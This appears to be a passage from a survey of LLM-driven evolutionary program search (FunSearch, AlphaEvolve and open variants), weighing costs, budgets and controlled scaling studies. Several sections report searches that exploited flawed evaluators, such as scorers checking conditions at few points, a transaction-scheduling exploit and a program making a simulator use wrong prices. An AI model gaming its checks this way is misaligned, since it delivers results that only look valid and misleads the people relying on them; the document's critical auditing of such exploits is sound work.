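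The researchers used the symmetry to search a smaller space, but they might never have thought of it without FunSearch's program. Fewer than 1% of full I(12, 7) sets have this symmetry, yet all three runs that found a full set found a symmetric one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that this is because symmetric sets take less code to describe.

In at least one later case, a larger budget matched the result of imposing a symmetry. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rebuilt FunSearch for working mathematicians in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025). One task was to place as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. In half-hour runs with a small model, imposing a symmetry raised the best result from 86 points to 96. One of eight GPT-4o runs, which cost about $20 each, also reached 96 without the symmetry. The choice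 of skeleton could matter even more. When they started from a full grid and evolved a rule for removing points, the evolved rules did worse on average than removing points at random.

### Davis's criticism

Davis gives the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for the symmetry and calls FunSearch one of the least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics. He mainly objects that the system uses the model only to vary a short function, without telling it the problem. A model with superhuman mathematical ability could not use that ability in this role.

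The basic point holds because the prompts left out the surrounding algorithm, but it is slightly overstated, since the description attached to the cap-set function mentions the cap set. FunSearch's results are therefore a limited guide to later systems. If the prompt doesn't show the model the problem, extra samples mostly produce more variations, and a better model may not help much. AlphaEvolve's prompts remove much of this limitation by including the problem description and earlier scores.

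Davis also asks which other problems the team tried, since the paper reports only successes. The 4-in-140 success rate comes from repeated runs on a problem where FunSearch is known to work, so the chance of success on a new problem could be much lower.

### What later users found

Ellenberg and colleagues tested seven models on eight-dimensional cap sets, with eight short runs each. The best of these 56 runs reached 448 vectors, well short of 512. They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 times as many tokens in a single run, on each of three problems and with two settings for how often to reset the islands.

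| Problem (higher is better) | Best of eight short runs, $4 in total | Long runs, $25 each |
|---|---|---|
| Cap sets, eight dimensions | 379 | 370 and 349 |
| Narrow admissible tuples (patterns related to gaps between primes) | 582 | 498 and 561 |
| Grid points without isosceles triangles | 90 | 90 and 86 |

No long run beat the best short run, although each long run used about six times as many tokens as the eight short runs combined. Ellenberg and colleagues suspect that a long run gets locked into its early choices because earlier programs keep reappearing in the prompts. There was only one long run per setting, so the result could partly be luck, but it favors restarting over continuing a run.

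Zhai and colleagues also found restarts useful. In their system, X-evolve, the model marks parts of a program as adjustable and lists alternatives for each, and ordinary code then searches the combinations. With a limit of 20,000 model calls, X-evolve found a cap set of size 512 in 3 of 5 runs when it regularly restarted the weaker half of its parallel searches, and in none of 5 when it didn't. They put the cost of 20,000 calls at about $18.

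That result isn't directly comparable with 4 in 140, although it looks like a huge improvement. A single X-evolve call can lead to hundreds of evaluated programs. X-evolve also prompted its model to compare entries at positions i and −i, a feature of FunSearch's own 512-vector program. And its models came out after FunSearch's solution was public, so their training data may have included it.

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) compares 2,100 model calls by an AI agent with FunSearch's two million programs and concludes that the agent's approach is more efficient. This comparison is invalid because the agent was developing an algorithm for finding recurring patterns in DNA, while FunSearch was working on I(15, 10). The two tasks have different scores, evaluators and levels of difficulty, so the ratio of roughly 1,000 to 1 doesn't show which method is more efficient. Smith's own controlled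 tests also weaken the claim, since seven of ten versions of the agent's loop failed to beat independent sampling from the same model and prompt.

FunSearch's results outside pure mathematics have held up less well. In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time and a rule must put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. On one type of simulated data, all ten FunSearch runs beat the standard "best fit" rule, which puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it. FunSearch's rules used 0.44% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.90% for best fit. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested ten rules, some written by language models and some by people, on 12 sets of benchmark problems, and found that best fit was a better all-round rule than any written by language models. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), which used FunSearch on a problem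 about permutations for about $10 in model calls, likewise notes that programs evolved for particular instances tend not to work well on others.

The largest recent gain in the cap-set bound came from new mathematics. X-evolve moved the bound from 2.2202 to 2.2203 by finding a set with n = 27. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026) then proved that multiplying copies of any one cap set together can never give the best possible bound. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) combined pieces in a different way and reached 2.2292. That is 0.0075 above the previous best of 2.22175, whereas FunSearch and X-evolve together had raised the bound by 0.0023. Lu's construction uses FunSearch's 512-vector cap set.

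## How much search do AlphaEvolve and its open versions need?

FunSearch used millions of model samples, whereas thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve, according to Novikov and colleagues. But each AlphaEvolve sample involves far more computation. FunSearch used a small model to write a function of 10 to 20 lines, which had to run within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve sends long prompts to two larger models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, and evolves programs that can be hundreds of lines long. Its evaluators can run for hours on many machines. If each candidate runs for 1,000 seconds, a limit AlphaEvolve has used on mathematical problems, 5,000 candidates would take 58 days on one machine. At 100 compute-hours per candidate, which the AlphaEvolve team considers feasible, the same 5,000 candidates would use 500,000 compute-hours.

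Only a few of those candidates become ancestors of the best program. Novikov and colleagues show one program, from a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, that evolved from a standard gradient-based algorithm in just 15 mutations. The same line of work produced a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method of the previous 56 years.

On its list of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases, improved it in about 20%, and fell short in roughly 5%. Novikov and colleagues point out that many of the matched results are probably already optimal, and so impossible to improve. For example, a search that improves 10 of 50 records has a success rate of 20%, but if only 25 of those records could be beaten, its success rate on those 25 is 40%. The choice of problems also helped, since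 the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to set them up.

At least one of the listed improvements is doubtful. AlphaEvolve lowered a bound in the third autocorrelation inequality from 1.4581 to 1.4557. This problem resembles the first autocorrelation inequality, but the function may take negative values, so the score should use the largest absolute value of the function convolved with itself. AlphaEvolve's evaluator instead took the absolute value of the largest value, which ignores deep negative dips. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve's function scores substantially worse than 1.4557 with the correct formula. The function behind the earlier bound has the same problem.

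Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code or said how many candidates each record took, and the figure of "thousands" describes typical use. The white paper plots score against the fraction of a compute budget, so readers can see the shape of the curves but not how much compute the search used. Google has published the record constructions without saying how many runs failed to reach them.

### The 67-problem study

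Georgiev and colleagues, including Gómez-Serrano and Tao, later ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures too, even on problems they tried only briefly. They don't give counts for each outcome, but report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems, improved it on several and fell short on others. The study is more informative about what a search needs besides samples.

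Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. Georgiev and colleagues expect that setting up a traditional numerical approach without prior code or knowledge would typically take much longer. The model calls could also be very cheap. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the most economical way to beat the published bound was to run the cheapest model many times, for a few dollars in total.

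Hints made a large difference. One experiment searched for small Nikodym sets in a finite plane of q² points. A set is Nikodym if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians know how to build one that leaves out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only on the order of q log q points. The researchers then added to the prompt that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, without saying how to do it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a constant fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually matched the known result. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about a million.

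In another experiment, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper with a complicated construction. It reproduced the construction within a few hundred iterations and slightly improved it for small primes. AlphaEvolve always did much better when the person writing the prompt was an expert on the problem. The researchers also found that their prompting improved with practice. Sample counts don't include this human input, and the Nikodym result suggests that one sentence of it can help more than a great many samples.

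The evaluator also had to be designed carefully, because some searches exploited evaluators that checked a condition, such as a function being positive, at only a limited set of points. A single search over related problems, with many different numbers of points and dimensions, gave better results than separate searches. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve best at constructions that were within reach of standard ideas but that nobody had taken the time to find. They doubt that it is the right tool where progress needs a deep new insight.

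### What the open systems change

OpenEvolve follows AlphaEvolve's cycle closely. By default it keeps a database of 70 programs and generates roughly 500 candidates per run. Its circle-packing example has two stages, first prompting the model for good constructions and then for a search algorithm that can start from them.

ShinkaEvolve tries to get more out of each evaluation. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, made three main changes to the cycle. One concerns the choice of parents. A program with score F and N offspring becomes a parent with probability proportional to

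σ(λ(F − median score)) / (1 + N),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much the score matters. Take a strong program for which σ is 0.9 but which already has five offspring. Its weight is 0.15. A program with the median score and no offspring has a weight of 0.5, so it is more than three times as likely to be chosen. This steers the search away from editing the same few programs over and over.

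The second change is a novelty filter. Before running a new program, ShinkaEvolve compares a numerical summary of its code with those of stored programs. If the similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. The third change is in how ShinkaEvolve chooses which model writes the next candidate. It increasingly favors the models in its pool whose candidates improve most on their parents. It gives disproportionate credit for large improvements and does not penalize failures, which rewards models that take risks.

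Lange and colleagues tested each change on circle packing. Always choosing the best program as parent produced fast gains that soon levelled off, while the weighted rule kept improving. Filtering out near-duplicates helped substantially, but adding a language model's judgement helped little more. The benefit of adapting the choice of model is less clear. They call its advantage over a fixed mix of models significant in the text, but write in the caption to the same result that it improves performance only slightly.

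*CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira et al., 2025) gives the model more of each program's history. When CodeEvolve refines a good program, the prompt includes the program's nearest ancestors, typically three to five, which show the changes that led to it. When CodeEvolve explores, a model first rewrites the prompt, and CodeEvolve leaves out the ancestors so that they don't constrain the new idea. Both kinds of prompt also include two or three other programs as inspiration. If the best score doesn't rise for five rounds, CodeEvolve explores more often.

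On the 26-circle problem, a plain version without these additions needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. With 32 circles, the full system beat AlphaEvolve's score, but the plain version never did. Versions with two or three inspiration programs and no ancestors also beat that score, while versions with ancestors and no inspiration programs did not. The search also failed to beat it without the MAP-Elites archive, when islands never exchanged programs, and when every island exchanged programs with every other. The best arrangement was a ring, in which each island exchanges programs only with its two neighbours. These comparisons use about three runs per version, so small differences may be luck.

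ThetaEvolve is built for much larger budgets. At each step it picks 32 parents and generates 16 programs from each, for a total of 512 candidates. GPUs process these in a batch much faster than they would process requests sent one at a time. In a test with 204,800 candidates on the same four GPUs, OpenEvolve took 63.6 hours and ThetaEvolve took 5.4. ThetaEvolve uses a single model and penalises programs that repeat a stored one. It can also train the model during the search.

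ThetaEvolve's most useful ablation for questions of scale varied the size of the database. It ran OpenEvolve's cycle using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and databases with room for 70, 1,000 or 10,000 programs. The larger databases also had more islands. Up to about 20,000 candidates, the search with the smallest database could progress faster, because its best programs became parents more often. After that it barely improved, while searches with larger databases continued to benefit from more candidates.

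The most efficient design depends on the budget. A harness tuned for a few hundred candidates may level off early with 50,000, and that plateau would be weak evidence about the model or the problem. ShinkaEvolve's comparison of parent-selection rules shows a similar pattern at a much smaller scale.

### Circle packing with 26 circles

The table compares published results on the 26-circle problem. For the rows marked "rerun", the developers of a competing system ran OpenEvolve or ShinkaEvolve themselves. Costs cover model calls only, and the ShinkaEvolve cost comes from Gideoni and colleagues.

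| System and model | Candidates per run | Cost | Runs | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Typically thousands | – | Best only | 2.63586 | – |
| ShinkaEvolve, several commercial models | 150 | About $12 | Best only | 2.63598 | – |
| CodeEvolve, Qwen3-Coder-30B | About 900 to pass AlphaEvolve | About $6 | 3 | 2.63598 | 2.63576 |
| CodeEvolve, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | About 400 to pass AlphaEvolve | Just under $35 | Best only | 2.63597 | – |
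| ThetaEvolve, 8-billion-parameter model, with training | 33,280 | – | 3 | 2.63599 | 2.63598 |
| ThetaEvolve, same model, no training | 51,200 | – | 3 | 2.63598 | 2.63595 |
| OpenEvolve, Qwen3-Coder-30B (CodeEvolve team's rerun) | Similar to CodeEvolve | – | 3 | 2.62450 | 2.54962 |
| ShinkaEvolve, Qwen3-Coder-30B (CodeEvolve team's rerun) | Similar to CodeEvolve | – | 3 | 2.61551 | 2.47568 |
| OpenEvolve, 1.5-billion-parameter model (ThetaEvolve team's rerun) | 307,200 | – | 3 | 2.17730 | 2.13130 |

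The 204,800 candidates we quoted earlier for ThetaEvolve come from the speed test, which used the 1.5-billion-parameter model. ThetaEvolve set its record with the larger model, using 33,280 candidates per run, which is still more than 200 times as many as ShinkaEvolve used for nearly the same score.

This table shouldn't be read as a scaling curve, because the top scores are so close together that they may be at or near the best possible packing. If so, a larger budget couldn't raise them much, and the table doesn't show how much extra candidates would help on a problem with more room for improvement.

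The table also mixes best scores with averages. In the CodeEvolve team's rerun of ShinkaEvolve, the best of three runs scored 0.14 more than the average, a gap more than a thousand times as large as the one between ShinkaEvolve's published score and AlphaEvolve's. If ShinkaEvolve's published run was the best of ten, for example, the result took 1,500 candidates and about $120 in total. The candidate counts also measure different things. CodeEvolve's count stops when the search passes AlphaEvolve's score, while ThetaEvolve's covers the whole run. ShinkaEvolve's count of 150 includes only evaluated programs, not the proposals that its novelty filter rejected, although each of those also required a model call.

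The models differ enormously. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) reports scores of only 2.23 and 2.26 for ShinkaEvolve with Qwen3-8B. Small models don't always do that badly, since the same model averaged about 2.63 with a simple greedy search and 512 candidates in experiments by Xing and colleagues. The difference must come partly from the harness, the prompt or the evaluation settings. The CodeEvolve team's reruns are the fairest comparison of harnesses in the table because they use the same model and similar budgets. They may still favor CodeEvolve, because the team knew its own system best and ShinkaEvolve's method of choosing between models can't help when there is only one.

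The prompts give different amounts of help. CodeEvolve's prompt gives AlphaEvolve's score to 16 decimal places as the target to beat, and suggests using known patterns and standard optimisation software. AlphaEvolve couldn't have had that target, because it set the record. The Nikodym experiment shows how much knowing that a better result exists can help.

The evaluators also differ in how strictly they check for overlap between circles. AlphaEvolve's allows none, ShinkaEvolve's tolerates errors of up to 10⁻⁷, and OpenEvolve's tolerates errors of up to 10⁻⁶. The ThetaEvolve scores in the table use OpenEvolve's rule. Shrinking each of the 26 radii by 10⁻⁶ would remove any overlap that this rule allows and lower the score by 0.000026. The later systems beat AlphaEvolve by about 0.00012, so tolerance can't explain that gain, but it could easily change the order of the later systems. Under strict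 rules, ThetaEvolve scores 2.63598308 and ShinkaEvolve 2.63598283, a difference about a hundredth as large as the possible effect of OpenEvolve's tolerance.

Finally, later systems may benefit from earlier solutions. AlphaEvolve's packing has been public since May 2025, so it may be in the training data of newer models. This probably doesn't explain ThetaEvolve's record. ThetaEvolve's packing is asymmetric, unlike AlphaEvolve's, and closely resembles ShinkaEvolve's, which appeared months after the release of the model ThetaEvolve used. Systems with web search can also look up earlier solutions directly. *EvoDuet* (2026) combines program search with web search, and its published queries include requests for ThetaEvolve's circle-packing code and optimised coordinates. A system that finds these can match the record with hardly any program search.

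Comparisons within one system avoid most of these problems. Without training, ThetaEvolve's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 2.63542 across three runs after 33,280 candidates and 2.63595 after 51,200. The best run improved by only 0.0000003 between those two points, so the extra candidates mainly helped the weaker runs catch up. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored far below the record, tripling the number of candidates from 102,400 to 307,200 raised the average from 2.03 to 2.10 and the best from 2.13 to 2.25.

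### Costs on other problems

These systems cost more to run on harder problems than on circle packing. Assumpção and colleagues list the cost of CodeEvolve's best run on each of nine problems. The runs cost $2 to $27 each with Qwen3-Coder-30B, or about $110 in total, and $17 to $77 each with Gemini 2.5, or about $514 in total. These figures exclude all the other runs. CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of the nine problems.

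The first autocorrelation inequality was among the failures. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound from 1.5098 to 1.5032. CodeEvolve's best run with Qwen took 54 hours and $23 but reached only 1.5134, worse than the bound known before AlphaEvolve. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few dollars of model calls to beat 1.5098 with AlphaEvolve. Evaluator time may explain part of the difference. CodeEvolve stopped each candidate after 360 seconds, while Wang and colleagues give AlphaEvolve's limit on this problem as 1,000 seconds.

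ThetaEvolve's results on the same problem show how much the starting point matters. Wang and colleagues first used Georgiev and colleagues' published starting program and prompt. After about 50 steps, or 25,600 candidates, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 1.5068, which beats the old human record but not AlphaEvolve. They then also gave the search AlphaEvolve's best function, and small adjustments to it lowered the bound slightly further. ThetaEvolve's published record of 1.503133, against AlphaEvolve's 1.503164, therefore depends on whatever compute AlphaEvolve used to find that function.

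Expensive evaluation can limit a search more than the price of model calls does. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to design part of the training objective for a language model, so scoring each candidate meant training a model with 556 million parameters on two billion tokens. They stopped after 30 rounds because of the cost.

More recently, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) also relied on heavy evaluation, using AlphaEvolve to evolve rules that choose moves by simulating how a game might continue. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the candidates, which played matches across 50 games against opponents that grew stronger during the search. Separate searches evolved advice for each game, such as estimates of who is winning, so that a general rule wouldn't score well because of good advice about one game.

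Unusually for this literature, Li and colleagues report results from all five of their runs. In every run, the evolved rule ranked first against 15 established methods on 360 new, computer-generated games. Five successes in five runs give an exact 95% confidence interval of 48% to 100% for the hit rate. The advantage was much smaller on 17 games where trained neural networks supplied the advice. The evolved rules ranked above PUCT, the standard method used in AlphaZero, in 53% of those games on average, which is statistically a tie. Li and colleagues list the substantial compute needed for the evolution as a limitation.

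## How does the best score grow when the budget is varied under control?

The published records come from such different systems that we can learn little from them about the effect of the budget alone. Two studies from 2026 varied the budget and held everything else fixed. Xing and colleagues varied the number of model calls in a run from 8 to 512 and tried many ways of dividing each budget between depth and breadth. Oved and colleagues, in *Evolution or Illusion?*, varied the number of separate runs up to 40 and the length of each run up to 200 rounds.

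### From 8 to 512 calls

Xing and colleagues used the greedy rule and split each budget of C calls into T rounds of N candidates. They tried T = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to C, with ten runs per split. They tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and Meta's open Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested two smaller Qwen3 models, but only up to 128 calls. The tasks were circle packing, max-min distance and Heilbronn triangles, all scored so that 1.0 matches AlphaEvolve's result.

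At each budget, Xing and colleagues took the split with the highest average score. For every model, this best average rose smoothly as compute increased. The smoothness comes partly from averaging, because individual runs improve in jumps that come at different times. When compute is measured in effective FLOPs, the curves for the more capable Qwen3 models nearly coincide on two of the tasks.

Much of the rise in the best score would have happened without feedback. With 128 calls to Qwen3-8B, the best split beat independent sampling by 0.119 on circle packing and 0.102 on max-min distance. With 512 calls, the advantage was only about 0.01 and 0.016, because independent sampling had nearly caught up.

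| Model and task, 512 calls | Independent sampling | Best split | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, circle packing | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-14B, circle packing | 0.926 | 0.980 | 0.07 |
| Llama, circle packing | 0.843 | 0.843 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, max-min distance | 0.944 | 0.960 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B, max-min distance | 0.867 | 0.981 | < 0.001 |
| Llama, max-min distance | 0.673 | 0.843 | 0.23 |
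| Qwen3-8B, Heilbronn triangles | 0.339 | 0.672 | 0.002 |
| Llama, Heilbronn triangles | 0.047 | 0.253 | 0.013 |

The last column gives the probability of a gain at least this large if the split made no difference. It accounts for the luck involved in picking the best of ten splits. Only three of the eight gains have a probability below the usual threshold of 0.05. The largest is on Heilbronn triangles, where independent sampling with Qwen3-8B reached only a third of AlphaEvolve's score and feedback doubled Qwen3-8B's score. Xing and colleagues conclude that depth helps when a capable model still has room to improve on independent sampling.

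### How fast the gap closes

To summarise all the splits at once, Xing and colleagues fitted this formula to each combination of model and task:

log(1 − V) = β₀ + a·log T + b·log N + c·log T·log N.

V is the average score, so 1 − V is the gap to AlphaEvolve's result. The coefficients a and b control how fast the gap shrinks as depth and breadth increase, and c controls how much each makes the other more useful. The logarithms are natural.

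For Qwen3-8B on max-min distance, the fitted values are β₀ = −0.590, a = −0.208, b = −0.290 and c = −0.106. With 16 rounds of 32 candidates, log T is 2.77 and log N is 3.47, so

log(1 − V) = −0.590 − 0.208 × 2.77 − 0.290 × 3.47 − 0.106 × 2.77 × 3.47 ≈ −3.19.

The predicted gap is e^(−3.19), or about 0.041. The next table compares the formula's predictions with the measured averages for other ways of allocating 512 calls.

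| Rounds × candidates per round | Predicted gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 512 × 1 (all sequential) | 0.151 | 0.180 |
| 256 × 2 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 128 × 4 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| 64 × 8 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| 1 × 512 (all parallel) | 0.091 | 0.056 |

The best split in the experiment had somewhere between 2 and 32 rounds and left a gap of 0.040, which agrees well with the formula. But the formula greatly overestimates the gap left by independent sampling. It predicts that the best split will leave less than half the gap that independent sampling does, but the measured difference between them was small enough to be due to chance.

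The negative c means that depth helps more when breadth is larger, and vice versa. Doubling the number of rounds closes 13% of the predicted gap with one candidate per round, and a third of it with 32. Starting from a single round of 32 candidates, four doublings reduce the predicted gap from 0.203 to 0.136, 0.091, 0.061 and 0.041. The proportional gain is the same each time, but the absolute gain falls from 0.067 to 0.020, and the last doubling takes eight times as many extra calls as the first.

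On circle packing, c is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and many splits do about equally well. For Qwen3-8B, the total budget alone explains 78% of the variation in log(1 − V) on that task, and the full formula explains 81%. On max-min distance, they explain 74% and 92%. The best depth also varies erratically with the budget, though the score at the best depth rises smoothly.

Extrapolating the formula would be risky, and Xing and colleagues call the fit "a descriptive summary, not a predictive law". They fitted it only to averages below 0.97, to exclude results close to the ceiling. For 512 sequential rounds of circle packing, a case above that cutoff, the formula predicts a gap of 0.023, but the actual gap was 0.003. On Heilbronn triangles it overestimates the score, predicting 0.81 for 512 sequential rounds where the runs averaged 0.64. For Llama on circle packing, it explains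 only a third of the variation.

Max-min distance also shows how a fit can be based on the wrong limit. Qwen3-8B's best programs on this task mostly build one arrangement that scores 0.9603 and can't be improved by adjusting its dimensions. If the formula held with ten times the budget, the best split of 5,120 calls would reach a score about 0.009 below 1.0. Scoring above 0.9603 would require a different arrangement, and the formula doesn't predict how many calls it would take to find one.

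### Why runs stall

That arrangement places five points evenly on an inner circle and eleven on an outer one. A program of about 15 lines can compute it. Three of ten purely sequential runs with Qwen3-8B ended with this construction, and one of those had found it by round 19. The other seven ended with scores between 0.58 and 0.95.

Six of those seven had adopted programs that call a numerical optimiser. Adopting an optimiser helped slow runs improve in circle packing, but here it left them stuck. The max-min objective has many poor local optima, and an optimiser that starts from a generic layout, such as a square grid, tends to leave two points too close together. One run accepted five optimiser-based programs in its first eight rounds and reached 0.675. It accepted nothing in the remaining 504 rounds because no later candidate scored higher.

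Heilbronn runs stalled for a related reason. One run produced invalid answers for 42 rounds, then found a valid one and improved it 13 times, reaching 0.951 by round 470. Its final program started an optimiser from 100 random layouts and required every point to stay inside the triangle. Another run adopted a program that only penalised points outside the triangle and scored 0.264 at round 46. Of the next 466 candidates, 465 scored zero, almost all because they put at least one point outside the triangle, and the run never improved again.

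In both tasks, a run's final score depends largely on the kind of program it adopts early. Breadth gives the model more chances to write the better kind before the run settles on a worse one, and depth then refines it. This would explain why purely sequential search did so badly on max-min distance. It also suggests that continuing a stalled run is a poor use of the remaining budget.

### Moving calls between runs

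Xing and colleagues built an allocator, BaSE, to exploit these differences. BaSE keeps ten greedy runs going and repeatedly chooses which one gets the next round of calls, with the total fixed at 512 calls. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the allocator has to balance runs that already score well against runs it has barely tried. One rule they tested, Thompson sampling, does this by drawing a plausible value for each run's potential and choosing the run with the highest draw.

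They tested BaSE on eight combinations of model and task. Averaging the published scores over all eight gives the following results.

| Method, 512 calls in total | Average score |
|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.793 |
| One greedy run | 0.817 |
| Ten greedy runs, next run chosen at random | 0.835 |
| Ten greedy runs, taking turns | 0.844 |
| BaSE with Thompson sampling | 0.886 |

The headline improvement of 12.3% compares the best of three bandit rules on each combination with the best of three island-based systems. Thompson sampling alone beats ten runs taking turns by 5%, which is a better estimate of what the bandit adds.

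Even that estimate is uncertain. On Heilbronn triangles with Qwen3-8B, BaSE with Thompson sampling and two candidates per round averaged 0.874, compared with 0.678 for a single greedy run, but its standard error was 0.174. With four candidates per round, BaSE scored 0.328 and the greedy run scored 0.550. BaSE also can't help when none of the runs is promising. With Llama and one candidate per round, all three bandit rules scored zero on this task.

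Running several searches and keeping the best may matter more than how the allocator chooses between them. Xing and colleagues measured the compute needed for 90% of resampled trials to reach 0.95 on max-min distance with Qwen3-8B. A single greedy run needed 657 × 10¹⁵ operations, compared with 200 × 10¹⁵ when the allocator chose between ten runs at random and 118 × 10¹⁵ with the best bandit rule. Pools of 5 to 20 runs usually did better than pools of 50, which spread the budget too thinly.

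Two other studies support cutting weak runs short. *ROAR* (2026) used records of past searches to decide when to stop a run and start a new one. On a polyomino-packing problem, this policy's final score was 18.9 points higher than that of a single 50-round run with the same total budget (95% confidence interval 11.6 to 25.6).

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested the idea by running 30 harnesses on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model calls in total. The models had 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, and each run used 160 to 1,600 calls. The baseline was the same greedy search that Xing and colleagues used.

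No harness was reliably better than this baseline. The strongest one chose its parent from the full history of programs 20% of the time and otherwise used the best program. Its advantage had a p-value of 0.023 by itself, but 0.68 after correction for the 30 harnesses compared. Complete OpenEvolve-style harnesses came last. Their extra components may still help with larger budgets, as ThetaEvolve's experiments with database size suggest.

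A run's early progress helped predict its final score. After a tenth of a run, the rank correlation between the current and final scores ranged from 0 to 0.47. By the halfway point, it exceeded 0.7 in 11 of the 12 combinations. Some correlation is automatic, because a best-so-far score can't fall and many runs barely improve in their second half. The current score can still be a useful guide to which runs to stop.

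Gupta and colleagues used this to design a schedule that starts 12 runs with various harnesses, then keeps the best five after a quarter of the run length, two after half and one after three quarters. Together, these runs add up to the length of five full runs. In simulations based on their recorded runs, the schedule averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for the best of five full greedy runs. More than 60% of that improvement came from the smallest model on Heilbronn triangles alone, where the score rose from 24.5% to 35.1%. With a slightly larger model on the same problem, the schedule scored 52.4%, below the baseline's 56.1%.

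### Forty runs of 200 rounds

Oved and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, with three search strategies. These were OpenEvolve; EvoX, which evolves its own rule for selecting programs; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it runs. Each strategy had a full budget of 8,000 candidates per task.

The table shows how much the expected best score rises when the number of full-length runs goes from one to forty. It omits transaction scheduling, where an evaluator exploit produced the highest score.

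| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 0.8% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Heilbronn triangles | 19% | 16% | 15% |
| Cloudcast | 53% | 14% | 6% |
| PRISM | 0.01% | 0.06% | 1.9% |

Increasing the budget fortyfold therefore raised the best score by anywhere from almost nothing to 50%. The small gains in circle packing are unsurprising, since single runs of either EvoX or AdaEvolve already averaged 2.61, close to the record of 2.636.

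PRISM, the server-scheduling task, is a clearer case of early saturation. EvoX reached its best result with 32 runs of 60 rounds, less than a quarter of the full budget. Its average for one run was 26.254 and its best from forty was 26.256, so nearly all its runs must have ended at about the same score. OpenEvolve's best was also 26.256, but AdaEvolve reached 26.788 with forty runs. AdaEvolve's single-run average was only 26.285, which would fit one or two runs scoring near 26.788 and the rest near 26.256. Someone who had tried only a few runs of each strategy would probably have concluded that 26.256 was the limit.

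Another of their examples of saturation is weaker. AdaEvolve gained nothing on transaction scheduling after round 40, but by then it had already found the exploit, which was its best program. More generally, the round at which the best score across all forty runs stops improving reflects only the top run, so it is weak evidence of when a typical run would stop improving.

The best way to divide a budget also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 rounds. The choice mattered little here because the two strategies' scores were almost identical. On Cloudcast, all three strategies did best with five to seven runs of more than 100 rounds.

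The ranking of strategies can reverse as the number of runs increases. The table gives the expected best scores on two tasks, with the rank in brackets.

| Task and number of runs | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast, 1 run (× 10⁻³) | 1.19 (3rd) | 1.33 (2nd) | 1.50 (1st) |
| Cloudcast, 40 runs (× 10⁻³) | 1.82 (1st) | 1.52 (3rd) | 1.59 (2nd) |
| Heilbronn, 1 run (× 10⁻²) | 2.955 (2nd) | 2.931 (3rd) | 3.039 (1st) |
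| Heilbronn, 40 runs (× 10⁻²) | 3.523 (1st) | 3.388 (3rd) | 3.498 (2nd) |

A strategy with a poor average can win with many runs if its results vary more, but neither example shows this conclusively. In a later audit, Oved and colleagues found that the top EvoX program on Cloudcast had made the simulator use wrong network prices, so EvoX's jump to first place may partly reflect an exploit. On Heilbronn triangles, EvoX leads by only 0.7% with forty runs, and that lead depends on one top run from each strategy. The evidence is better for the broader point that rankings from one run are unreliable. Resampling the runs showed that, on every task, the order of the strategies settled only after a large part of the budget had been used.

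### How small these experiments are

The largest runs in the study by Xing and colleagues used 512 calls, whereas FunSearch needed nearly 4,000 times as many for its full I(15, 10). A 512-call run with Qwen3-8B takes around 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, which a single modern GPU could perform in well under an hour at its rated speed. AlphaEvolve can use far more compute than this to evaluate one candidate. The budgets in the study also span only a factor of 64, so it would be hard to tell slow growth from an approaching plateau.

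Oved and colleagues ran a larger grid, with 108 million to 309 million tokens for each strategy and task. But each run still had only 200 rounds, and GPT-5-mini is a small version of a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. The other controlled comparisons mostly used open models that fit on one GPU. None of the grids included a frontier model, so the fitted coefficients may not apply to one.

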